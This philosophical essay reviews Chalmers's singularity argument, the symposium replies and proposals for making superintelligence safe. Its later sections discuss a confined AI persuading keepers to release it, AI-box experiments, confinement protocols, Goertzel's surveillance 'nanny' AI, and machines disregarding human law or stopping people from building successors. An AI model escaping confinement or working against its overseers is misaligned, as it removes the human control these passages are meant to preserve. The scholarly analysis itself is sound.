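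Jürgen Schmidhuber told philosophers to stop discussing the singularity so abstractly, because AI research had nearly reached it. He cited his Gödel machines, programs that would rewrite themselves after proving that a change was an improvement. Chalmers was wary of bold claims from researchers promoting their own frameworks, especially since working versions of these machines lagged far behind the theory.

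Two commentators thought people should not spend much time on the subject. Drew McDermott, a Yale AI researcher who had commented on Chalmers's draft, was more worried about environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett about our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if others are more important. If there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, he wrote, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions about the environment.

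Chalmers had laid out his argument in premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. By his own account, this only partly worked. Of the seven firm sceptics, he thought Bringsjord, McDermott and Arkady Plotnitsky had engaged with the premises in detail, and the other four had expressed scepticism without really doing so.

### Whether people could build a mind

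Several critics thought that AI would lack something essential to human intelligence. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield pointed to understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen to a body in the world, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn to culture. According to Awret, Greenfield argued that the brain does not compute and that values, understanding and wisdom depend on consciousness.

Chalmers answered that he had never equated intelligence with processing information. He said that a reader who thinks intelligence is really understanding can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout. The argument would then be that people will be able to build machines with human-level understanding, then machines with more, and that those machines will build others with more still.

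Chalmers's reply to Greenfield is too quick. In the 2010 article, the claim that emulating a brain would produce AI was almost true by definition, because Chalmers had stipulated that intelligence is a matter of behaviour. If intelligence means understanding, that is no longer so, and someone who agrees with Searle will deny the claim. Chalmers would have done better to repeat his stipulation. A machine that behaves as if it understands engineering can design other machines, so the explosion does not depend on whether Greenfield would say the machine understands.

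Heylighen's objection is stronger. *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) argues that intelligence depends on a rich, constant exchange between an organism's senses, its movements and the outside world, so an AI confined to a computer would never become superintelligent by improving itself. Chalmers replied that engineers can give the AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate its environment along with its brain. He admitted that this would take more resources but thought the argument would otherwise still work.

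That reply shows that a machine could have what Heylighen says it needs, but not that it could keep improving quickly. Chalmers expects each generation after the first to take less time because its hardware is much faster than a brain, but a robot that learns by handling things must wait for the things to move. If every generation needs a few years of experience in the physical world, a faster processor will not shorten those years. A simulated world could run faster, but only to the extent that the simulation is accurate and takes little computation. Heylighen's point is therefore a stronger objection to the speed of the explosion than to its possibility.

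Heylighen also suggested that machines without values might stop improving, much as they would if they ran short of resources. Chalmers replied that Heylighen's only reason for doubting that machines would have values is that values need a rich environment, which a machine could have. Heylighen did expect superhuman intelligence, but from a "Global Brain", a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies. This is closer to Chalmers's view than it sounds, because Chalmers counted people whose thinking relies partly on nonbiological parts as artificial. In 2012 he also wrote of intelligent "systems" instead of machines to allow for an explosion among enhanced humans.

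Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies, objected that the brain might be too complex to emulate soon, and that evolution might have required too much complexity for anyone to repeat it soon either. Awret reports that Plotnitsky also doubted that people could simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as they liked. Chalmers had assumed they could when he argued that people can simulate any machine by simulating its smallest parts.

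Chalmers replied that he thought people would be able to simulate individual brain cells, their connections and the way these change by the end of this century. He allowed a second century for any important structure inside neurons and for the brain's overall organisation, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science". He also pointed out that people do not have to copy the history of evolution, only to find some similar process that ends in intelligence.

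Plotnitsky is right that Chalmers gave no proof, but Plotnitsky's doubt about microscopic physics is a weak objection. People think normally despite the constant random disturbances in a brain at body temperature, so an emulation does not have to be exact down to the last particle. The remaining question is how much detail is enough. Three centuries is generous, though Chalmers did not explain why he allowed three rather than ten.

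Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, was doubtful. He argued that existing AI suggested human-level AI was a long way off, and that building a machine more intelligent than ourselves would require complete knowledge of our own minds. Chalmers replied that the state of AI in 2012 might cast doubt on predictions of human-level AI within years, or perhaps decades, but hardly on a prediction of AI within centuries. Even cautious forecasts from 2026 put full automation around 2040, which makes Chalmers's position the safer one.

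On self-knowledge, Chalmers argued that people could emulate a brain by brute force without understanding it, then work out the theory by experimenting on the emulation. Artificial evolution and machine learning might never need the theory. This answers Aleksander's objection as far as human-level AI is concerned. To go further, people who had only an emulation would have to understand it well enough to improve it, and Chalmers had said that emulation was hard to extend. The objection therefore has some force against emulation but very little against machine learning, where a programmer can improve a system without being able to explain how it works.

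### Evolution and lucky planets

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), though on Chalmers's side, raised a more serious problem for the first premise. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* examines his argument that people should be able to produce intelligence because evolution did. It compares two possibilities. In one, evolution produces human-level intelligence on most planets that have life. In the other, this takes so much luck that it happens on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either case, all observers will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, so the fact that it evolved on ours seems to be no evidence of how hard it was.

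Whether it is really uninformative depends on a disputed question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom explained the dispute with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1000. You are one of these people, and you learn that your room is one of the first ten.

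According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from all observers like you. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. You are certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, and have a one in a hundred chance of being there if it landed tails. If you learn that you are in one of those rooms, the probability of heads is therefore 1/(1 + 1/100), or 100/101.

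Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that many observers exist. On this view, tails starts out a hundred times as likely as heads because it creates a hundred times as many people. Learning your room number exactly cancels this advantage, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

The objection to Chalmers stands under the self-sampling assumption alone if the group consists of evolved intelligent beings, because every member will see that evolution succeeded on its planet, however rarely it does so. The self-indication assumption gives nearly the opposite result. If intelligence evolved easily, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us as there would be if it needed extraordinary luck. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should therefore come to think easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard evolution. Shulman and Bostrom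 noted that this person should still bet on easy evolution even if other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times more probable. They also noted that the same reasoning makes people certain that there are infinitely many observers like us if they start out giving that any chance at all.

Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption. But an argument for AI that relies on it also has these consequences, and many readers will think that a principle that settles the size of the universe by reasoning alone is a poor basis for an engineering forecast.

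Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that would count even without the self-indication assumption. Observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but not that it evolved anywhere else. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to get at a bucket of food. Since evolution got this far several times from the same start, doing so probably did not require extraordinary luck.

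Shulman and Bostrom describe three limits of this evidence. Octopuses and crows may think in ways that could never be scaled up to human intelligence. All these animals inherited their nerve cells from a common ancestor, and nervous systems of that kind evolved only once, so that step might have taken a lot of luck. No other animal has reached human-level intelligence, though this may be because people drove their nearest rivals to extinction.

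The timing of our evolution also gives a clue to how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Call a step in evolution hard if it would normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. Among planets where every hard step happened in time, the chance that all *n* steps were finished by a given fraction *f* of the habitable period is roughly *f*ⁿ. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have about 1.1 billion habitable years left, so *f* is about 0.8. About 21 per cent of successful planets would have produced intelligence as early as ours did if there were seven hard steps, and about 1 per cent if there were twenty. Earth's history is therefore unlikely to contain dozens of hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom inferred that at most one has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors parted from those of chimpanzees. Timing does not favour very easy evolution either. The physicist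 Brandon Carter had argued that if intelligence normally appeared quickly, we should not expect to have arrived so late.

Even if evolution was not lucky, repeating it on a computer could take far too much computing power. Shulman and Bostrom started with insects, of which there are about 10¹⁹. At 100,000 neurons each, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they rounded up to 10²⁵ to cover all other animals. Simulating a billion years of this neural activity in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations a second, depending on how much detail each neuron requires. The most powerful supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers had been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, so at that rate the gap would close in 100 to 190 years.

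That is within Chalmers's "centuries", but it assumes that hardware keeps improving at the same pace throughout. A cleverer search would need less computing, since most natural selection acts on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that the reduction might be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, and that nobody had a good way to estimate it.

Chalmers had little to add to this and agreed that octopuses were good evidence. He still thought the evolutionary argument worth taking seriously, but he now relied mainly on the emulation argument. He was right to make this change. It was still a loss, because the evolutionary argument had been the centre of his New York talk and, unlike the emulation argument, does not depend on scanning a brain in sufficient detail.

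### Computational classes

Selmer Bringsjord, who runs a laboratory for AI and reasoning at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, was the only philosopher among the firm sceptics. His argument comes from computability theory, which sorts machines by the problems they could solve with unlimited time and memory. Ordinary computers and the idealised machines that Turing described in the 1930s belong to a class that Bringsjord calls M2. No machine in this class can solve certain problems, such as working out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. A machine that could solve such problems would belong to the higher class M3.

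According to Chalmers, Bringsjord mainly argued that a machine in M2 can never create one in M3, so ordinary AI can never lead to AI++. He also argued that humans are in M3, in which case AI, confined to M2, will never even catch up with us.

Chalmers replied that intelligence, in the ordinary sense of the word, has little to do with these classes. If human minds are in M2, so are the minds of mice and apes, and Einstein was enormously more intelligent than a mouse. Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein is near the top of M2. Similarly, M2 includes both a chess program that loses to beginners and one that beats the world champion.

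Chalmers saw little reason to believe that human minds are in M3. But if they are, and we are part of nature, some natural process must go beyond what computers can do. Engineers could then try to use that process in a machine. An ordinary computer might even build the machine for them. Computability theory limits only what a computer can create from its own resources and its digital inputs and outputs. A computer that controlled laboratory equipment could issue an unremarkable series of commands that led physical processes to assemble an M3 machine.

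Chalmers wins this exchange. Bringsjord's main argument works only if superintelligence means belonging to a higher class, and neither Good nor Chalmers meant that. Chalmers's reply is weaker on timing. If human thought does depend on some unknown noncomputational process, people would have to discover it and then learn to build with it, and he gave no reason to expect that within a few centuries.

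Bringsjord has not changed his mind. In 2026 he recommended his "modal argument for hypercomputing minds" on his website as a warm-up for a forthcoming work on whether AI will match human intelligence or exceed it.

### An unsurprising conclusion

Robin Hanson accepted all three of Chalmers's premises but complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. At many mental tasks, civilisation is already as far ahead of our ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago as they were of mice. Average IQ scores in rich countries have also been rising by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect. If such trends continue, Hanson argued, superintelligence will arrive within a few centuries even without an intelligence explosion.

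Chalmers replied that three IQ points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people who qualify as AI+ but would leave them far short of AI++. Cultural and economic growth is more powerful, but by Hanson's account it had taken a hundred thousand years to open a gap as large as the one between mice and people. Hanson expected the next such gap to open within centuries, and Chalmers objected that he gave no argument for such an enormous speed-up.

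Hanson had in fact given one. The human population doubled about every hundred thousand years when people foraged, and about every thousand years once they farmed. The industrial economy has doubled about every fifteen years. If the growth rate jumps again by a similar factor, the economy will double every few months, and Hanson expected this jump within a century or so. Two earlier jumps are weak evidence for a third, but Chalmers should have answered the argument.

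Even with the extrapolation, an argument like Chalmers's is still needed. Something has to cause the next jump, as farming and industry caused the earlier ones, and Hanson himself had proposed intelligent machines in his 2008 article. The trend would make it less surprising if machines could have that effect, but it doesn't show that they could.

Hanson also objected to the phrase "within centuries", and developed the objection in *When Is "Soon"?* after reading the reply. He described the scenario he had debated with Yudkowsky, in which a harmless-looking machine in a basement becomes powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world. He suspected Chalmers of relying on something like this whenever critics pressed him, while claiming to discuss any great increase in intelligence over the next few centuries. Hanson wrote that if everything speeds up together, our descendants might pack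 a hundred thousand years of change into three hundred and cope with it as our ancestors did. Anyone who says that something will happen soon therefore has to say what it will be faster than. A patient would not mind a cancer growing ten times faster than expected as long as other things, such as the search for a cure, went a hundred times faster.

This is the best point in the exchange, and it exposes a gap in Chalmers's argument. His second and third premises each allow only decades, rather than centuries, for their step. But decades could still be slow if human institutions were speeding up as well. Whether institutions would speed up depends on whether people could keep up with the machines, which Chalmers's argument does not address.

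### Simulated worlds and human yardsticks

Jesse Prinz had told Chalmers at New York University that extinction was more likely than a singularity, and he defended this view in print using one of Bostrom's arguments. Bostrom had pointed out that an advanced civilisation could run a huge number of simulated worlds containing people like us. There would then be many more simulated people than unsimulated ones, so we would probably be simulated. Prinz reasoned that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already, and the superintelligent beings it produced are simulating us. They would presumably destroy us before we reached AI++ and became a threat.

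Chalmers had some sympathy with Bostrom's argument but denied that our creators would need to destroy us. He thought most simulations would run with nobody watching. Scientists already leave large batches of simulations running overnight and look only at the statistics in the morning, and superintelligent beings might do the same with millions of universes. He thought the great danger to creators comes from watching the simulated beings, so those who don't watch have little to fear.

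Neither man had any evidence about how such beings would behave, and the reply is only a guess. Statistics are also output, and a mind clever enough to guess that somebody would read them could try to influence them. But Prinz's argument leaves Chalmers's intact even if it succeeds. Prinz predicted a catastrophe, which is one of the defeaters Chalmers had allowed for, and his argument needs a singularity to have already happened somewhere to produce the creators. The ordinary causes of extinction on Prinz's list, such as disease, weapons and environmental destruction, are also defeaters. Chalmers wrote that he was happy enough with the conclusion that there will be a singularity unless something stops it.

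Dennett (2012) had less to say about the explosion. In *The mystery of David Chalmers*, he praised the article as reasonable, then read it as a detective story that Agatha Christie could not have plotted more tightly. He thought its real subject was Chalmers's view of consciousness. According to Chalmers, Dennett's only concrete objection to the explosion argument was that any measure of intelligence people devise will be human-centred and will therefore distort what it measures.

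Chalmers replied that such a measure will at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would matter enormously. He added that the argument might still hold on a less human-centred measure.

The reply is fair, but Dennett could have pushed the point further. Chalmers had admitted in 2010 that the argument fails on some measures of intelligence. People might care about exam results, for instance, without having any reason to think that machines will improve their marks by 10 per cent each time. For the argument to work, Chalmers needed an ability that does grow in this way and that brings with it something people care about. Dennett's remark points to the difficulty of finding such an ability, although he did not say so.

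### Shrinking gains

Of the commentators, McDermott came closest to addressing the core of the argument. He objected that a series of ever smaller gains would reach a limit, and Chalmers replied that his definitions rule such a series out.

Chalmers is right on the point of logic. But McDermott had called the argument "unsound", which logicians also say of an argument with a false premise, and his complaint makes sense as an attack on the premise that every generation will achieve the required gain. Chalmers answered that the mere possibility of shrinking gains is no reason to expect them, which is true, but the same holds for steady gains. McDermott also may not have had an entirely fair hearing, because a misunderstanding led the journal to print a faulty draft of his commentary. He later posted a corrected version.

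McDermott also argued that no method of making AI can be extended without limit. According to Awret, he rejected all three methods that Chalmers considered extendible (direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution). He also doubted that hardware was extendible, because breakthroughs in its design come in unpredictable jumps. Chalmers replied that he needed an extendible method only for the short distance from AI to AI+. Beyond that, he expected more intelligent systems to keep inventing new methods, and he never supposed that a single method would lead all the way to AI++.

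This is a good answer to the objection about methods, but it depends entirely on the systems' ability to invent new ones. Chalmers referred McDermott to his own 2010 discussion of diminishing returns and hill-leaping, and complained, justifiably, that McDermott had not addressed it. Still, he conceded that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible.

Chalmers's fallback argument started from McDermott's own remark that it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence that can support a civilisation were also the highest level possible. Chalmers thought it would be just as surprising if our level were anywhere near the highest, since the range of possible programs is vast and evolution has explored only a small part of it.

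Chalmers argued that even if human minds are close to the limit of intelligence, speed and numbers might take machines most of the way to superintelligence. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. It would exceed us by at least as much as we exceed dogs, if not quite as much as we exceed mice. McDermott had allowed that there might be hundreds of AI+ systems, and Chalmers thought hundreds of these beings would be better still.

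The example makes the case look stronger than it is. Five years is about 160 million seconds, so the being would have to work 160 million times as fast as the whole project. It could perhaps do the calculations that fast, but the project also had to build enormous factories to separate uranium and make plutonium, and quick thinking could not do that in a second. The fallback also has the same weakness as in 2010, because it relies on speed. If McDermott is right about the limit, the world would be transformed, but without the explosion that Chalmers set out to defend.

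### The teaching explosion

One objection came from outside the symposium. When Chalmers discussed the argument at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience remarked that what applies to designing machines may also apply to teaching people. Chalmers turned this into a version of Good's famous passage. In his version, a superteacher is a teacher whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teachers also train other teachers, so a superteacher could train even better ones. This would lead to a "teaching explosion" that left the results of today's education far behind.

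Hardly anybody will believe this, so the task is to find the faulty step and check whether the original argument contains it too. Chalmers suggested two possible faults. First, we may not be able to train a superteacher at all, because the methods that produce ordinary teachers may not work at that level. Second, a teacher who is 10 per cent better than another may not be able to produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching than the other's pupils. Teachers would also improve less and less for the same effort as they approached the limits of the human brain.

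A defender of the intelligence explosion can say that designing machines differs from teaching on these points. A teacher has to work with the pupil's existing brain, while a designer can add memory, change the program or replace the hardware. This difference probably explains why generations of teachers training teachers have not led to an explosion, but it removes only one known obstacle, and machine design may have limits of its own. The parody shows that an ability can reproduce itself, and improve as it does so, without growing by a constant fraction each time. Good's words fit both cases equally well, so the difference between them has to come from facts about machines that Good did not supply.

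The parody bears directly on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers regretted that none of the commentators had focused on the thesis or on what he called the structure of intelligence space, meaning how possible minds are arranged and how easy it is to get from one to a better one. He thought the success of his argument, and the prospects for a full-blown singularity, might depend largely on those questions.

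His regret was reasonable, although some commentators had come close to the subject. Awret summarises Aleksander as arguing that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability, which amounts to denying the thesis. The shrinking gains McDermott describes would also contradict it. As Chalmers and Awret describe them, neither exchange produced evidence about how much better at design a more intelligent system would be. Chalmers had offered only the comparison between Turing and an average person. David Thorstad, whose objections Harris summarises, was one of the philosophers who later made the thesis their main target.

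## How to make the outcome good

Chalmers uses the explosion argument to conclude that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it. In the middle part of his 2010 article, he asks what people could do to make a good outcome more likely. He does not try to settle whether a singularity would be good overall, because he is unsure what the world would be like afterwards and how to value such a world. He distinguishes between what would be good for us and the people we care about and what would be good from a neutral point of view. If machines replaced humanity altogether, it would be bad for us, but someone who thinks that more intelligent and complex lives are worth more could see it as an improvement.

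Chalmers divides the possible precautions into internal constraints, which concern a machine's own abilities and values, and external constraints, which concern its relations with people. He admits that business or military competitors may ignore precautions that would slow their work. He largely sets aside how anyone could impose the precautions, which is a serious gap because the argument he heard at West Point against stopping AI research applies equally to slowing it.

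### Internal constraints

The simplest precaution is to limit what a machine can do. People might build one that answers questions or carries out set tasks but has no goals of its own. Chalmers thinks such a machine could be a useful first step, but he thinks the restriction would not last. In his view, the best way to make a machine intelligent may be to give it general intelligence, and somebody would eventually build one with the full range of human abilities, if only by emulating a brain.

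Emulation has an advantage here because an emulated person would probably start with the original's basic values. Other values might change with circumstances. For example, an emulation that wants to survive, as people do, might come to care more about other emulations than about us. Human values are also far from perfect, but we at least understand their faults. Chalmers therefore favours human-based AI, meaning emulated or enhanced people, on grounds of self-interest. He thinks the moral case is less clear, since people might be able to create a better species.

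Chalmers thinks emulation alone will not take us far beyond human intelligence. Somebody would have to alter an emulation to make it much more intelligent, and each alteration might also change its values, so we would have most reason to trust emulations when they were least powerful.

Other kinds of research may succeed first, and Chalmers thinks it unrealistic to deter them. Designers would then have to give their machines good values. He suggests that a machine should value human survival and well-being, obey human commands, and value much of what people value, such as peace, justice and scientific progress. If designers build a machine that wants people's values to be fulfilled, whatever those values are, it might do this by changing what people value. A machine that instead values peace and science for their own sake might compete with people for things they both want.

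Awret also reports the writer Pamela McCorduck's objection that human values are too varied for any simple scheme of this kind. Chalmers does not say whose values should count when people disagree.

How much control designers have over a machine's values depends on how they build it. If they write the program by hand, they can write the goals too, for instance as a utility function, which assigns a score to every outcome. If the machine learns or evolves, they can only reward or select the behaviour they like. This shapes its values only indirectly, because a machine that cares about people and one that helps them to serve its other goals may behave the same way as long as helping serves those goals.

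Good values also have to last through many generations of machines. Chalmers notes that in an emergency, a well-meaning machine might have to create a powerful successor without time to get the successor's values quite right. A small error could be disastrous. He thinks people could not expect to survive in the long run under a superintelligence that valued science but was indifferent to human existence.

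Yudkowsky had proposed designing provably friendly AI. Before switching a machine on, its makers would prove that it will always have certain benign values and that so will every machine it creates. Chalmers thinks it optimistic to expect the first AI to be built this way, but he regards such a proof as an ideal to aim for. Without one, he would have people make sure as well as they can that the first machines above human level share our values, and then let those machines work out how to pass the values on. This leaves the hardest part of the problem to more capable minds, but it offers no remedy if people get the first generation's values slightly wrong.

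Chalmers also suggests giving the first machines a strong aversion to creating successors. People could then study each generation before deciding whether to allow another, which would produce a "cautious intelligence explosion". In effect, this uses one of his defeaters, unwillingness, to slow the process. Designers would have to specify the aversion carefully, because a machine that is averse to successors existing, and not just to creating them itself, might try to stop people from building them. The aversion also restrains only the machines that have it, so a single competitor who leaves it out could start a fast explosion.

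### Hume and Kant

Most of this assumes that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have almost any values. Chalmers associates that view with the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who held that values are independent of reason. Bostrom's superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclip factories fits Hume's view, since nothing is wrong with its reasoning. Immanuel Kant held instead that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would also be fully moral.

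If Hume is right, greater intelligence will not correct bad values, and the goals people give the early machines may determine what happens from then on. If Kant is right, and intelligence and rationality go together, a sufficiently intelligent machine might reject the values people gave it as irrational. People would then have less control over later machines, but those machines might have better values than ours. The intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion" with it, and Chalmers says we could then presumably expect superintelligent machines to be benign.

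Chalmers leans towards Hume's view without being certain of it. He gives no direct argument for it, but he questions several steps in the reasoning from intelligence to goodness. A machine may be intelligent without being rational. Kant's kind of rationality may already include morality, so a highly intelligent machine could lack it. And even if intelligence does influence values, it need not push them towards morality. Chalmers's own definitions make the step from intelligence to rationality look especially weak, because he measures intelligence by behaviour, and a machine could be superb at designing other machines without being rational in Kant's demanding sense.

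Chalmers warns that people who write about AI tend to take for granted Hume's view that goals and reasoning are separate. Engineers can build limited systems that work this way, but he does not find it obvious that every AI would, or that human minds do.

Kant's view is also less reassuring than it sounds. Chalmers had allowed that replacing humanity with something better might be good from a neutral point of view, and a perfectly moral machine that agreed might replace us for moral reasons. Designers who don't know which philosopher is right are safer assuming that Hume is. If they instil good values and Kant turns out to be right, they have wasted some effort, but if they rely on reason to make the machines moral and Hume turns out to be right, nothing will correct their mistake.

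Awret places two of the commentators nearer to Kant. Schmidhuber's Gödel machines can rewrite their own values, and Tipler thought that a superintelligence must be honest because good science requires honesty. Neither case gives Kant's view much support. A Gödel machine must use its existing goals to judge whether a change is an improvement, as Hume would expect. Tipler's machines would have to be honest about their data but could still be indifferent to us.

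### Simulated worlds and the seven maxims

Even if the makers of a machine believe its values are good, they need to check. Chalmers recommends creating the first nonhuman AI systems inside simulated worlds. A machine in a simulation can't directly attack people or compete with them for space and energy, as a machine with a body could. People can also watch how it behaves in many settings before they give it access to our world.

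Chalmers no longer presents a simulated world as leakproof, as he did at the Summit, because a superintelligence could almost certainly get its keepers to release it. They would be tempted to do so anyway, since many of the benefits of superintelligence may depend on letting it out. Keeping information from the machine would not fully solve the problem, because humans designed the simulated world and it contains clues about them.

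Chalmers therefore sees confinement as a way to gain time while machines are still near the human level. It helps that an explosion inside a simulation can go only as fast as the host computer allows, though this limit is otherwise a drawback. If people dislike what they see, they could run the simulation more slowly while they work on something else. Chalmers opposes simply switching it off, which he thinks would be a form of genocide if its inhabitants were conscious. If people like what they see, they could open the simulation up in stages, first allowing limited communication and later giving the machines bodies in our world and access to their own code.

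Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011) proposed a more secure protocol for confining an AI. Chalmers praised the analysis but doubted that people should keep a benign AI confined forever, since somebody would probably release an AI eventually, and it would be better if that AI were benign.

In a footnote, Chalmers condenses his advice into seven maxims, which amount to the following:

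1. Make human-based AI first, if you can.
2. If you can't, give the AI values that are friendly to humans.
3. Make the earliest AIs averse to creating successors.
4. Go slow.
5. Build AI inside virtual worlds.
6. Allow no red pills, meaning no way out from within.
7. Let in as little information as possible.

These maxims do not all fit together. An emulated person would already know a lot about humans, so the last maxim makes sense only for nonhuman AI. Even there it conflicts with the second, because a machine that values human well-being needs some idea of what humans are and what is good for them. If it learns this in detail, it will know much of what its makers wanted to keep from it. Chalmers does not discuss this conflict, but his plan to open up the simulated world in stages suggests a compromise, in which the machine learns about us only after showing good character in other ways.

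### What came from the Singularity Institute

Chalmers writes that others had discussed his main themes many times, mostly outside universities, and that he wanted to analyse them and bring them to the attention of philosophers and scientists. On instilling values, he refers readers to the Singularity Institute's book-length web document on Friendly AI, which he says covers most of the same issues in much more depth.

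Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes the design features that a benevolent AI would need and analyses how its psychology might differ from ours. According to the Alignment Forum, it deals with the structure of a machine's goal system, not with which goals the machine should have. The Singularity Institute's announcement lists self-improvement and directed evolution among the document's topics. Chalmers also credits Yudkowsky with the idea of provable friendliness, and he cites Yudkowsky's 2002 experiments in which one person played a confined AI and tried to persuade another to let it out. So the Institute had already worked on the main problems with both internal constraints (keeping a machine's values good while it improves itself) and external ones (the gullibility of its keepers).

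Chalmers names no source for several other parts of the discussion, including the division into internal and external constraints, the phrase "leakproof singularity" and the slow explosion in which early machines avoid creating successors. He mentions that the Institute had more specific maxims, but says they required a machine built around explicit goals, which might not be how people first reach AI.

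Chalmers's most philosophical contribution was to contrast Hume's view, on which intelligence and values are independent, with Kant's, on which rationality leads to morality. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already argued that a superintelligence need not want what people want, so the Humean view was familiar. By adding Kant's view, Chalmers turned an assumption into a question that moral philosophers already knew how to debate.

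Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had spoken at the 2007 Summit, judged the explosion argument similarly. In *Superintelligence*, an essay on Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) wrote that informed readers already knew Chalmers's core arguments from Vinge, Kurzweil and others, and that the analytic treatment "yielded some value".

### Goertzel's nanny

Goertzel and Hanson each proposed a way of controlling superintelligence. Goertzel suggested building one powerful machine to hold back all the others, and linked this idea to Chalmers's claim that unwillingness is the most likely defeater. According to the abstract of *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, people might deliberately create a mildly superhuman machine with surveillance powers, either to prevent a singularity permanently or to delay it until they understand how to bring one about safely.

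Goertzel's magazine essay *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) had given the details. The nanny would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and command a huge number of robots. Its goals would include abolishing disease, scarcity and involuntary death, and preventing any technology that threatened its work. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

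Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technology, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, and that people will be less and less able to monitor it. He thought a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable even if it were possible. He compared the AI nanny to government, saying he disliked both but thought them necessary. He admitted that installing the nanny would require either one party seizing power or far more cooperation between governments than existed.

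Goertzel's case depends on the claim that a nanny would be much easier to build than a Friendly AI. The nanny would not rewrite itself, so its makers would not have to prove that its values would survive radical self-improvement, but they would still have to get its goals right. GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute thought making a nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems of Friendly AI. As a safeguard, Goertzel proposed making the machine open-minded about whether it had misunderstood its goals, but he conceded that it might misunderstand that instruction too.

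Chalmers worried that a nanny AI would probably be obsolete by the time it was ready. At any given level of intelligence, a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI because it also needs all the controls, so somebody will probably build an ordinary AI one level higher first. A worldwide project with far more resources than any competitor might avoid this, but a single breakaway group could wreck it.

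Goertzel had already argued that the nanny would deal with smarter rivals by supervising us as an intelligent person might supervise a room full of chimpanzees. That may be true once the nanny is running, but Chalmers's objection concerns the years before anyone switches it on.

### Hanson's contracts

Hanson had found the explosion argument's conclusion unsurprising, and he thought the danger was familiar too. Older generations have always worried that younger and more capable ones will treat them badly or abandon their values. Many people now deal with the first worry by saving for retirement, and strangers usually honour the arrangement. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposed extending this method to machines, calling strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts the most promising way to reduce conflict with superintelligences. People could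 use bequests to pay later generations to keep certain loyalties.

The payments could be small because interest accumulates. At 3 per cent a year, 1,000 dollars grows to about 369,000 in two centuries. Courts now enforce few such bequests because they dislike letting the dead control the living. But if contract law became firmly established, Hanson argued, our descendants would hesitate to break old agreements for fear of undermining their own. He thought this far easier than proving that no future machine could ever develop bad values. The comparison is too favorable to his proposal, since Chalmers had not expected anyone to achieve such a proof.

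Chalmers had already answered an earlier version of this proposal in a footnote to his 2010 article. Hanson had suggested that machines obeying the law matters more than their sharing our values, and Chalmers objected that a far more powerful machine with different values would have little incentive to obey our laws. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers added that we might have nothing to offer the machines that is worth more to them than what they could take. Old and young people differ much less in power than humans and such machines would, and he pointed to what has happened when invading societies met indigenous ones. Whether the machines respected our legal system would depend on their values, so Hanson's method could not replace instilling those values.

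Chalmers's example also weakens the argument that machines would be afraid to undermine contracts, because settlers often kept their agreements with one another while breaking their treaties with the people whose land they took. According to Overcoming Bias, Hanson wanted machines and people to share institutions, so that a machine could not cheat us without damaging its own courts. This would help as long as the machines needed courts that included us.

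### Outside and inside the explosion

If people do set off an explosion, they may not be able to tell how it is going. Hutter compared what people would see from outside with what the machines would experience, imagining a society of intelligent programs living in a virtual world on ever better computers. In an inward explosion, the amount of matter stays fixed while the computers become more efficient. People could at first record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind until they could measure only crude statistical properties. The information might even look like random noise, as perfectly compressed data does. In an outward explosion, the machines turn more and more matter into computers. People would have to compete for resources or flee, and eventually they could not flee fast enough.

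The programs might not notice anything either. If the whole virtual world ran twice as fast, its inhabitants would also think twice as fast, so nothing would seem to change. They could detect the difference only by looking out at our world, which would appear to slow down. Hutter concluded that perhaps neither side would ever witness an intelligence explosion.

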